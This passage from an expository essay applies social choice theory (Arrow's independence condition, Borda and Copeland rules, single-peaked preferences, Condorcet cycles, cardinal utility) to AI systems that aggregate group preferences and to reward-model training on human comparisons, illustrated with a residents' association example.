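None of these rules fully prevents the AI from influencing the result by choosing which options to list. Without solar panels on the list, the reserve would have beaten the roof 5–4. With the panels listed, the roof wins. Holliday and Pacuit consider this the right result. The panels beat the reserve 7–2, so they aren't a spoiler, and the reserve's supporters have to accept that a large majority preferred something else. On this view, an AI may change the outcome by finding an option that people prefer to the leading one, but not by adding worse versions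 of an option it favours.

### Whether independence is worth keeping

Independence compares two profiles over the same options, so it does not directly cover a change in the list of options. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, connects the two by treating an unlisted option as one that everybody ranks last. If the two tenants move the more expensive quote to last place, their ranking becomes BAC, and the Borda count gives the roof eight points and the panels seven. This reverses the group's ranking of those two and so violates independence.

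Arrow seems to have treated the two ideas as one. He defended independence by arguing that if a candidate dies after people vote, the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody's preferences change in this example. The list of candidates gets shorter instead, and scholars still disagree about whether Arrow confused two conditions. He later added that a society can observe people's preferences only among options it could have. That would be a reason to ignore rankings of imaginary options, but both solar quotes are real, and the AI can observe how people rank them.

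Gerry Mackie objects that "irrelevant" has two meanings here. Floridians' rankings of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between Bush and Gore because Lincoln wasn't running. But the independence condition also excludes voters' views of Nader, who was on the ballot.

A better argument for independence comes from a result by John Patty and Elizabeth Penn, which *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) discusses. Patty and Penn proved that independence is equivalent to this condition: if one voter swaps two neighbouring options on their ballot, the group's ranking can change only for those two. This condition would help an AI that infers people's rankings from their messages. If it wrongly guessed that a tenant preferred the roof to the dearer panels, the mistake couldn't affect the choice between the roof and the original panels. Under the Borda count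 it could, and in the five-voter example two such mistakes would change the winner.

Maskin accepts that independence protects elections from spoilers but thinks it is too strict, because it prevents a rule from taking account of how strongly people feel. He argues that rankings contain some evidence of this strength. Suppose three options have a high, a middle and a low value to a voter, and we don't know beforehand which option has which value. If the voter ranks C between A and B, the gap between A and B is the whole distance from high to low, whereas if they rank C first or last, the gap is only part of that distance. So a voter who ranks something between two options probably cares more about the difference between them.

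Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, under which the group's ranking of two options may also depend on how many options each voter places between them. The Borda count is the only rule that meets both this condition and several others that nearly all familiar rules meet, such as equal treatment of voters and of options. Maskin's proof assumes a continuous mass of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by adding the condition that small changes in voters' preferences shouldn't have large effects. The supporting conditions matter because other rules can also satisfy the weaker condition, as Gendler (2024) shows in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*.

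This is a good argument when nobody has tampered with the list. But it assumes that, before seeing any ballots, we have no reason to expect voters to rank one option in a particular place relative to another, and voters were always going to rank the AI's second quote next to the first. The tenants put it between the panels and the roof. By Maskin's reasoning, this would suggest that they care more about that choice than the owners do, but it shows only that the quote is for solar panels. Maskin also argues that the weaker condition still rules out spoilers, but his definition covers only an option that some voters move from last place to first. The more expensive quote changes the winner even though it moves only from last to second.

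Holliday and Pacuit reject independence for a different reason, and their argument applies to two of the association's earlier profiles. The roof beats the panels 2–1 in the cyclic profile (ABC, BCA, CAB), and still does when Member 2 moves the roof up one place and makes it the Condorcet winner. Independence therefore requires the same verdict on those two options in both profiles. But when the roof is the Condorcet winner, its 2–1 win is a good reason to rank it above the panels. In the cycle, every option has a 2–1 win over another, so a rule that treats all members equally and all options equally can't count one of those wins without counting them all. Holliday and Pacuit compare this to calling someone tall, which depends on who else is in the room. They call the failure to notice this dependence on context the "Fallacy of IIA" (IIA stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives).

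Their replacement, *Coherent IIA*, requires that if one option defeats another, it also does so in any other profile where everyone ranks those two the same way, unless the new profile contains new or stronger cycles involving them. A cycle can therefore remove a defeat, but the defeat can't be reversed while everyone's ranking of the two stays the same. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) gives the short proof. Suppose the roof defeated the panels in one profile and the panels defeated the roof in another, with everyone ranking the two the same way in both. Deleting all the other options reduces both profiles to the same two-option vote, which can't contain a cycle. Coherent IIA would then require each option to defeat the other in that vote, which is a contradiction.

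The Borda count fails this test, because it reverses its ranking of the roof and the panels when the tenants change their minds about a third option. Split Cycle passes, and Holliday and Pacuit prove that no rule meeting Coherent IIA and five more familiar conditions settles more pairs. But besides giving up independence, Split Cycle doesn't always produce an ordering. Among the thirteen members, the roof defeats the reserve and the reserve defeats the door, yet the roof doesn't defeat the door. In 1987 Nick Baigent proved that if a rule must produce an ordering, must never reverse a pair because preferences about a third option changed, and must meet Arrow's other conditions, then there is someone whose preferences the group can never contradict. An AI that needs a full ranking, in case the first choice falls through, has to accept either reversals or a member with that kind of veto.

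The Copeland rule satisfies a weaker form of independence. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method for Final Four and Final* (2025) traces it to Ariel Rubinstein, who in 1980 required only that the ranking of two options not depend on contests between other options. How the roof ranks against the panels may depend on whether each of them beats the reserve, but not on whether the reserve beats the door. This limits how far an error can spread, but adding clones of an option can still change the result.

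### Voters who misreport their rankings

Voting rules that give up independence have long had a reputation for encouraging dishonest voting. The owners who favor the roof could undo the effect of the AI's second quote by pretending to prefer it to the panels. If one of them submitted the ranking ACB, the roof and the panels would tie at six points, and if two did, the roof would win 6–5. When critics raised this problem with Borda, he reportedly replied that his scheme was for honest people. Two medieval advocates of ranked voting, Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth.

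Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that the problem is much more general. Their theorem concerns rules that always choose exactly one option, without using chance, from any rankings the voters might submit. If at least three options can win under such a rule, then either one voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or there is some set of rankings where a voter can get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking.

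Iain McLean argues that voting rules should satisfy independence because dropping it leads to "gross manipulability", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle once each has a fixed tiebreaker. An association with three or more options can't rule out manipulation unless it appoints a dictator or limits which rankings its members may hold. Otherwise, it can only choose rules that make manipulation harder or less rewarding. With only two options, nobody can gain by voting against the one they prefer.

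An AI that runs the vote also affects how easy it is to cheat. The owners' trick works because they know how the tenants will vote. If the AI reported running totals as rankings came in, the last people to answer could work out which false ranking would help them. Collecting all the rankings before showing anyone a result would be safer. Inferring rankings from ordinary messages wouldn't solve the problem, because people who know the AI reads their messages can exaggerate in them.

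### Preference training as a Borda count

When developers fit one reward model to many people's comparisons, they are in effect applying a voting rule, the Borda count. They do this even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views (An and Du 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*).

The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into predicted choices. If answers *y* and *z* have scores *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*), the model predicts that a person will prefer *y* with probability σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as *r*(*y*) rises further above *r*(*z*). Training adjusts the scores to minimise a loss, the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made.

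Now suppose that the developers have unlimited data and can give every answer whatever score fits best. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the resulting scores rank the answers exactly as a Borda count would:

1. Let *P*(*y* over *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*. The slope of the loss with respect to *r*(*y*) is proportional to the average, over the answers *z* that *y* might face, of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*(*y* over *z*).
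2. At the minimum this slope is zero, so the win rate that the model predicts for *y*, averaged over its opponents, equals its real average win rate. The real average win rate is the Borda score of *y*, up to a change of scale.
3. Every answer faces the same pool of opponents (a comparison with itself counts as a tie), so the predicted win rate is the same increasing function of the score for all of them. A higher Borda score therefore means a higher *r*, and the reverse.

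Suppose raters split as in the five-voter example, with 60 per cent ranking three answers ABC and 40 per cent ranking them BCA. On average B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with the other two answers, A wins 60 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. The best-fitting scores are about 1.54 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model then predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do.

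The next stage of training exaggerates the gap. In the standard formula, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the original model's probability times e^(β*r), where β controls how strongly training favors answers with higher r. If β is 10 and the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives B about twenty times as often as A.

The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which may be sensible for a model that talks to everybody. Halpern and colleagues also mention the standard complaint that the rule rewards blandness.

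Many developers process the data in a way that changes the rule. They ask several people about each pair of answers and train only on the majority's verdict. The average win rate of an answer is then the share of head-to-head contests it wins, so the scores follow the Copeland rule instead. In the example A beats both B and C, so A now comes first. A step that looks like routine cleaning has replaced one voting rule with another and changed the winner. (If the majorities form a cycle, no single set of scores can match them all, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show.)

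### Near-copies in the training data

In preference training, too, an AI usually drafts the list of options, which are the answers that people compare. Language models tend to give the same few answers in many wordings, and paraphrases are harder to remove than exact duplicates. The number of paraphrases of an answer may depend almost entirely on how the developers sampled the answers.

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, 55 per cent prefer A to C, and 70 per cent prefer B to C. The average win rates are 57.5 per cent for A and 55 per cent for B, so A gets the highest score. The model then produces a paraphrase of C, which people like exactly as much as C. A's average falls to about 57 per cent and B's rises to 60 per cent, because B does especially well against C and is now in effect compared with it twice. B now gets the highest score, although nobody's opinion has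 changed.

Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard Bradley–Terry training has this weakness and proposed a repair, which Halpern and colleagues describe. The repair places the answers in a space where similar answers lie close together, and weights each one by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. Two paraphrases therefore split roughly the weight that one would have had. The training then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers and adds a small penalty for extreme scores. In the example, A would come first again.

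The proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually as answers do, so that they split almost evenly between two nearly identical answers. The more expensive solar quote doesn't fit that assumption, because all five voters agree on which of the two quotes is better. If we give the roof half the weight and each solar quote a quarter, the weighted count still puts the panels first. The repair also leaves developers to decide what counts as similar. A computer may classify two medical answers that differ only in the dose as paraphrases, though the difference could matter a great deal to a patient.

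### When training overrides unanimous preferences

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, and so does Bradley–Terry training when every answer can have its own score. Real reward models must also score answers that nobody has rated, so they calculate scores from features of the answers, and changing one answer's score changes the scores of others. Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can make training violate unanimity. For *linear* reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, they found cases in which every rater prefers one answer to another but the best-fitting model gives the other a higher score.

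Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with an example that needs only one rater. Three answers have two features each: *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 0) and *c* = (−0.1, 0.1). The rater weights the features 0.5 and 1, so the answers are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and the rater prefers *a* to *c* and *c* to *b*. A linear model is trained on all three comparisons, with a limit on the overall size of its weights, so that raising one means lowering the other. Because both comparisons with *a* involve a large difference in the first feature, the model puts nearly all its weight on that feature. Its weights are about 1 and 0.06, so it scores *b* at 0 and *c* at −0.09, which reverses the rater's preference between them.

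With several raters, disagreement keeps the weights small without an imposed limit, because a large score gap between two disputed answers fits some raters' choices badly whichever answer it favors. The scores can then contradict everyone's preference between two answers if those answers are nearly alike and the answers in the disputed pairs are very different.

This problem seems rare with large groups of raters, because they seldom agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional training. If a developer has a model compare answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one answer could easily be better than another on all three, and training could still give it the lower reward.

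Unanimity can fail even with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters. Their construction for polynomials again uses a near-copy. Everyone prefers one of two almost identical answers to the other, but disagreements over the remaining answers force the model to give the preferred one a lower score.

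One solution is to stop fitting scores by minimising a loss. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) describes a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to PO* (Pareto optimality, or unanimity). It allows only rankings that a linear model could produce and that contradict no unanimous preference. It gives first place to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that such a ranking can put first, then fills each later place the same way. The rule also matches the majority on every pair whenever a linear model can, which standard Bradley–Terry training sometimes fails to do.

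Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training but change the data. If the differences between the compared answers point equally often in every direction and are all the same length, no kind of comparison can outweigh the others in training. Under some further assumptions, linear training then respects unanimity, even for pairs that nobody compared. No real dataset looks like this, but developers could get closer by choosing which answers people compare or by giving rare kinds of comparison more weight. Even with this ideal data, the trained scores can contradict a majority whose preferences are consistent.

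## When preferences rule out cycles, and how often cycles occur

Majority voting breaks only one of Arrow's conditions, and only when the majorities form a cycle. If the residents' association never had a cycle, its AI could use plain majority votes and wouldn't need most of the rules in the last section. Premise 3 of the objection is that failures arise in cases an AI will meet. For some questions, the members' preferences rule out a cycle in advance.

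### Options on a line

Suppose the association is deciding only how much to spend on the roof this year: nothing, 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 euros. Member 1 wants to spend 12,000, Member 2 wants a 4,000-euro patch, and Member 3 wants to spend nothing. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each member likes amounts less as they get farther from their favourite in either direction. This doesn't determine how a member ranks amounts on opposite sides of their favourite, so Member 2 could prefer spending 8,000 to spending nothing, or the reverse.

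In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences never produce a cycle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He also showed that if the members are ordered by their favourite amounts, the middle member's favourite wins. Here the middle member is Member 2, whose favourite is 4,000. Member 2 prefers 4,000 to any larger amount, and so does everyone with a lower favourite, because the larger amount is farther from what they want. The middle member and everyone on one side always make up a majority, so 4,000 beats every larger amount. The same argument works against smaller amounts, so the middle member's favourite is a Condorcet winner.

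The AI may also need a second choice, so the rest of the ranking has to be consistent too. Assume nobody is indifferent between any two amounts, and suppose majorities preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one member. Someone in both of the first two ranks the amounts ABC, someone in the second and third ranks them BCA, and someone in the third and first ranks them CAB. A cycle therefore needs all three rankings, and each amount comes last in one of them. But with single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle amount last, so a cycle can't occur.

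Longer cycles are impossible too, because each contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

The middle member isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, since a different member may be in the middle next year. It is also hard for members to gain by lying about their favourite amounts. If the AI asks for everyone's favourite amount and takes the middle one, Member 1 gains nothing by asking for 20,000, because the middle answer is still 4,000. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that members may hold any ranking.

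With an even number of voters, ties can make the group's ranking inconsistent. Suppose Member 1 is away, Member 2 ranks the amounts 4,000, 8,000, nothing, and Member 3 ranks them nothing, 4,000, 8,000. Spending nothing ties with both 4,000 and 8,000, so a consistent ranking would have to put 4,000 and 8,000 level, but both members prefer 4,000. In 1980 Hervé Moulin suggested adding a "phantom" voter, an extra ballot with a fixed single-peaked ranking, to make the number odd. The association would have to choose that ranking beforehand, because if the AI filled in the phantom's ballot after seeing the others, it would be making the decision itself.

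The proof that there is no cycle uses only one consequence of single-peakedness, that among any three options there is one nobody ranks last. The proof also works if there is one nobody ranks first, or one nobody ranks in the middle, because each option takes each position once in the rankings that make up a cycle, ABC, BCA and CAB. In 1966 Amartya Sen called this more general condition *value restriction*. For example, if every resident ranks the reserve either first or last, nobody ranks it in the middle, so the roof, the panels and the reserve can't form a cycle, even if the residents' rankings aren't single-peaked along any line.

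### A second dimension

Now suppose the AI manages two budgets, one for repairs and one for panels. Member 1 wants to spend 10,000 euros on repairs and 4,000 on panels, Member 2 wants the reverse, and Member 3 wants to spend 4,000 on each. We can plot each plan with repairs on one axis and panels on the other, and assume that each member prefers whichever plan is closer to their ideal.

In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when a vote like this has a Condorcet winner. If the number of members is odd and no two share an ideal, the winning plan must be one member's ideal, and the other members must form pairs whose ideals lie in exactly opposite directions from that plan. This is because if most of the ideals lie on one side of any straight line through a plan, a majority would gain from a small move toward that side. Only Plott's arrangement prevents this for every line through the plan.

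For three members, his condition requires their ideals to lie on one straight line. The residents' ideals form a triangle, so every plan loses to some other plan. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, call this kind of symmetry highly unlikely in large national elections.

Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that when no plan satisfies the symmetry condition, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any plan to any other. The table gives an example, with all amounts and distances in thousands of euros.

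| Repairs, panels | Who votes for the change | Distance from Member 1's ideal | From Member 2's | From Member 3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | (starting plan) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 7.5, 7.5 | Members 1 and 2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 7.5, 1 | Members 1 and 3 | 3.9 | 9.7 | 4.6 |
| 1, 1 | Members 2 and 3 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4.2 |

After three votes the association spends only 1,000 euros on each budget, although all three members preferred the plan they started with. McKelvey's theorem guarantees that such a path exists, but not that a group will follow it. For that to happen, somebody has to propose these plans in this order, and the members have to vote without looking ahead.

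The AI could avoid the problem by asking members to vote separately on the amounts for repairs and panels. For repairs, the members' favourites are 10,000, 4,000 and 4,000, so the middle one, 4,000, wins. The vote on panels also produces 4,000. Neither vote can cycle, because each concerns a single amount.

But the AI could also ask how much to spend in total and how much more to spend on repairs than on panels. The favourite totals are 14,000, 14,000 and 8,000, and the favourite differences are 6,000, minus 6,000 and zero. The middle answers are 14,000 and zero, so the association spends 7,000 on each budget. Both procedures avoid cycles and use the same preferences, but the second spends 6,000 euros more, so whoever writes the questions still has a good deal of power.

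### Which decisions lie on a line

Some of an AI's standing instructions look like points on a line. The association might vote on the minimum balance for its reserve, the largest bill the AI may pay without asking, or the temperature of the stairwell. A company might let its users vote on how long a chatbot keeps their messages.

An amount of money doesn't guarantee single-peaked preferences, however. Suppose Member 1 thinks patching the roof is a waste and would rather do nothing than patch it, though a full repair would be best. The three rankings could then be:

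- Member 1: full repair, nothing, patch
- Member 2: patch, full repair, nothing
- Member 3: nothing, patch, full repair

The full repair beats doing nothing, doing nothing beats the patch, and the patch beats the full repair, so there is a cycle. Member 1's view is reasonable, and it is common wherever a half-measure costs money without solving the problem. The AI shouldn't assume that a line exists just because it can order the options by price. If it has everyone's full rankings, it can check whether one does.

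Answers from a language model are much less likely to fit on a single line. People might have single-peaked preferences about length alone, but answers also differ in accuracy, tone and willingness to help. A list of rules for a model has at least as many dimensions. The choice between roofs, panels and savings also isn't obviously about having more or less of one thing, unless the members come to see it that way.

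Discussion might help them do so. Some political theorists argue that people who talk a decision over can agree on what the issue is about without agreeing on what to do. Suppose the members of the association, whose original rankings formed a cycle, decide that the question is how ambitious to be this year. They place the panels at one end of a line, the roof in the middle and the reserve at the other end. Member 2 might then move the roof above the reserve, the same change that made the roof the Condorcet winner when the leak got worse. The new rankings (ABC, BAC and CAB) are single-peaked on this line, although each member still has a different favourite.

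List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) made the first empirical test of this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2013. They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, and then answers again. For each issue, they looked for the line that fitted the largest share of participants' rankings. That share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement about what to do didn't fully explain the increase.

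This is encouraging for an AI that could arrange a discussion before a vote, but the study measured how closely preferences fit a line, not how many cycles deliberation prevented. The briefing material may also influence which line voters use. An AI that wrote it could present the association's choice as one about ambition or about how soon the money pays for itself. The two framings would order the options differently and might produce different winners.

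### What chance alone would produce

If we know nothing about the members' preferences, we could treat every ranking as equally likely. With six strict rankings each, three members can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. As the overlapping majorities showed, a cycle in one direction needs one member with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Three members can hold these rankings in six ways, and the cycle in the opposite direction can also arise in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6 per cent, contain a cycle.

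With very many voters, the chance of a cycle rises to 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 8.8 per cent. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), Liu, Long and colleagues instead assume that every way of dividing a large population among the six rankings is equally likely, which gives about 6 per cent.

The chance that there is no Condorcet winner rises with the number of options. If there are many voters and every ranking is equally likely, the chance is about 17.5 per cent with four options and about 49 per cent with ten.

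Social choice theorists call the assumption of equally likely, independent rankings *impartial culture*. It makes calculation easier but describes people poorly, because it treats the residents' rankings as unrelated to one another and to the state of the roof. If water is coming through the ceiling, all three residents are likely to rank the roof higher.

In a large group, the assumption also splits opinion almost evenly on every pair of options, so chance decides each majority. Even a slight shared leaning changes this. If each of 10,000 voters independently has a 52 per cent chance of preferring A to B, a majority for A is almost certain. The majorities then follow the population's leanings, and a cycle will appear only if those leanings form one.

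### Cycles in real votes

Most elections record only each voter's first choice, which isn't enough to detect a cycle. By 2010 researchers had studied only 265 elections for cycles. Van Deemen (2014) reviewed the evidence in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* and concluded that the question was "still unsettled". The data have improved much since then.

Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which 424,413 people rated parties or presidential candidates on an eleven-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared every pair of parties or candidates. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top. Among the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had one, and it disappeared when the researchers reweighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They examined all 8,099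 sets of three parties or candidates and found cycles in five, or 0.06 per cent.

Several close majorities don't make a cycle likely. In the Dutch survey from 2017, the liberal party D66 led the conservative VVD by only 15 respondents out of 938, and the VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 8. Reversing both results would have produced a cycle, but the simplest way to do that would have been to add 16 people who all ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third. Only about one respondent in twenty had that ranking.

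Ideology explains part of this. Respondents tended to rate a party lower the farther it stood from them on the left–right scale. But one dimension usually wasn't enough to account for the ratings. Three were needed in 49 per cent of the elections, and two in another 34 per cent.

McKelvey's theorem assumes that any point on the map can become a proposal. The survey covered at most nine parties or candidates, so the theorem doesn't predict chaos in those elections. A short list can have a Condorcet winner even when the whole map doesn't. If the residents could choose only among their three ideal budgets, for instance, Member 3's plan to spend 4,000 on each would beat both of the others 2–1.

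Ballots from ranked-choice elections point the same way. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of votes:

| Votes | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked-choice elections in the United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 73.6% |

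The last row is the most relevant to a residents' association. The online polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots. Some of the other polls may have lacked one only because of a tie, which is common in small groups. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports an analysis by Andrew Myers, who runs the service. In his analysis, 83 per cent of non-political polls with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner. The share was 98.8 per cent for those with at least 300 votes, but few of the groups that might share an AI assistant have that many members.

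*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports figures that separate ties from cycles. In its varied collection, which includes sports results as well as votes, 86 per cent of elections had a Condorcet winner. In another 8 per cent, some option beat or tied with every other. In the remaining 6 per cent or so, every option lost to at least one other, which can happen only if there is a cycle. That share was 35 per cent in one group of datasets, the rankings of cities.

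Premise 3 is therefore very weak for an AI that serves a national electorate choosing between parties. It is more plausible for small groups with long lists of options and for choices that no political party has organised into left and right.

### The Minneapolis cycle

A few documented cycles do come from large electorates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll about whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister. The first known case in an American political election came from Ward 2 of Minneapolis, which elected a council member by instant runoff in 2021. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, give the head-to-head results for the three leading candidates:

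| Result | Votes |
|---|---|
| Yusra Arab beats Cam Gordon | 4,324–4,098 |
| Cam Gordon beats Robin Worlobah | 3,708–3,635 |
| Robin Worlobah beats Yusra Arab | 4,056–4,037 |

The count eliminated Gordon and then elected Worlobah by 19 votes. According to the City of Minneapolis' *2021 City Council Ward 2 election results* (2021), a recount examined all 9,799 ballots. If ten voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner, so there would have been no cycle at the top.

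Nearly a third of the voters who ranked any of these three candidates ranked only one of them. Their preferences between the other two could easily have removed the cycle or widened its margins. The missing rankings also affect how to resolve the cycle. Dropping the result with the smallest margin, Worlobah's 19-vote win over Arab, would elect Arab. But Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the winner under ranked pairs and Schulze. This fits versions of those rules that measure a win by the winner's votes instead of the margin, since Gordon's 3,708 votes against Worlobah is the smallest winning total. An AI that collected complete rankings wouldn't face this ambiguity, because every comparison would have the same number of votes.

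The second documented American case was a 2022 school board election in Oakland. It was the first case in which voters could rank every candidate, according to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023). The head-to-head margins were 46, 299 and 557 votes, so this cycle too had one narrow result. If the AI sets aside the narrowest result in such a cycle, only a slim majority is dissatisfied. In the association's cycle, by contrast, two-thirds of the members object to whatever the AI chooses.

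### Few people and many options

An AI can draft far more options than anyone would put on a ballot. Liu and colleagues study this for preference training, where a model can produce any number of answers to the same prompt and only a few people, called labellers, judge them.

A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Liu and colleagues show that, if there are no exact ties, it can represent any majority preferences without a cycle, because the answers can then be put in order and given descending scores. This holds for any method of assigning single scores, not just Bradley–Terry training.

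Liu and colleagues then prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of answers grows. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose three labellers rank 30 answers and all rankings are equally likely. If we divide the answers into ten separate groups of three, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44 per cent. With 300 answers, it is over 99 per cent. The true chances are higher, because the calculation leaves out every other set of three answers that could form a cycle.

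A cycle among poor answers wouldn't matter much if one good answer beat them all, but that also becomes unlikely. With three labellers, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers mean about half the chance. A rough argument for equally likely rankings gives the same rate:

1. An answer wins only if no other answer is above it in two of the three rankings.
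2. If it is a fraction *u* of the way down each ranking, about *nu*² of the *n* answers are above it in any given two. For this number to stay small, *u* has to be around 1/√*n* or less.
3. The chance of being that high in all three rankings is about (1/√*n*)³. Multiplying by the *n* answers that could be the winner gives 1/√*n*.

Liu and colleagues extend both results to the Luce model, a more realistic assumption in which better answers have higher weights. Each labeller ranks the answers from the top down, and the chance of picking an answer next is proportional to its weight. One answer's weight can exceed another's only by a limited factor, however many answers there are. This limit is a substantial assumption, because real models also produce answers that almost everyone considers terrible.

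The labellers in the Luce model all share the same weights, and their disagreement is random. If one answer has a higher weight than another, most of a large population would prefer it, so unequal weights can't produce a cycle in the population. The predicted cycles come from asking only a few people, and adding labellers would gradually remove them if the set of answers stayed the same. The theorem is therefore good evidence that a small panel's majorities can mislead a developer, but weak evidence that the public's preferences are cyclic. Liu and colleagues note that labellers usually rank only a few answers in practice, and that training stops before it takes full effect.

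In the residents' association, however, the three people are everyone the AI serves, not a sample, so asking more people wouldn't help. If the AI drafts 300 different plans for the building and the residents' rankings are anything like random, there will probably be no Condorcet winner. It would do better to offer a short list or to vary only one thing at a time. If it varies only the size of the reserve, for example, and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, there will be a Condorcet winner even among 300 options.

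A reward model can also hide cycles by failing to distinguish between answers. If three answers form a cycle but the model's internal description makes two of them look identical, the model sees only two options and no cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that richer descriptions reduce the error from merging different answers, but can increase the error from fitting single scores to cyclic preferences. Their experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers show this trade-off, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. (They describe the result of Liu and colleagues as one about growing numbers of annotators, but it is the number of answers that grows.)

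Those experiments measure errors in fitting the data, not how often three answers form a cycle. Nobody appears to have published that rate for a dataset in which several people judge the same AI answers. To measure it, researchers would need the same panel to compare every pair among at least three answers to each prompt, and the panel would have to be large enough to tell a real majority from a chance one. In preference datasets, different people often judge different pairs, so the pooled results can look cyclic even if the whole group would have produced a consistent majority ranking after seeing all the answers together.

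## Using strength of preference

In the association's original cycle (ABC, BCA, CAB), the rankings give no reason to pick one option over another. The members may not care equally, though. Member 1 lives under the leak and may want the roof far more than Member 3 wants to save. Suppose the AI could measure each member's *cardinal utility*, a number for how much an option is worth to that member, and could use the same unit for all three:

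| | Roof | Panels | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 7 |

Adding utilities always produces an ordering, because each option gets a single total and totals can't form a cycle. The totals for the roof and the panels depend only on the utilities members assign to those two options, so independence also holds, and nobody is a dictator. Adding meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for utilities. It also shows how much better one option is than another, which the AI needs to know before it risks hiring a cheap roofer.

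Arrow left out strength of preference on purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that even if we could measure it, nobody could say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's.

### Why the sum needs a common unit

Suppose the AI had measured Member 2 in a unit a tenth the size. Member 2's scores would be 0, 50 and 40, and the panels would win with 54 points to the reserve's 43 and the roof's 12, although Member 2 feels exactly as before. (Moving the zero point does no harm. Adding 100 to all of Member 2's scores raises all three totals equally.)

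In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that measuring utility within each person doesn't help unless we can also compare people. The theorem keeps Arrow's conditions and adds that the group's ranking must stay the same if we change the unit or the zero point of anyone's scale. The reasoning is short:

1. By independence, the group's ranking of the roof and the panels can depend only on the members' scores for those two.
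2. Member 1's scores for them are 10 and 4. By changing the unit and the zero point, we can turn these into any two numbers of which the first is larger, such as 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999.
3. None of these changes may affect the group's ranking, so all that can matter about Member 1's scores is that the roof's is higher.
4. The same goes for every member and every pair. The rule therefore uses only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies to it.

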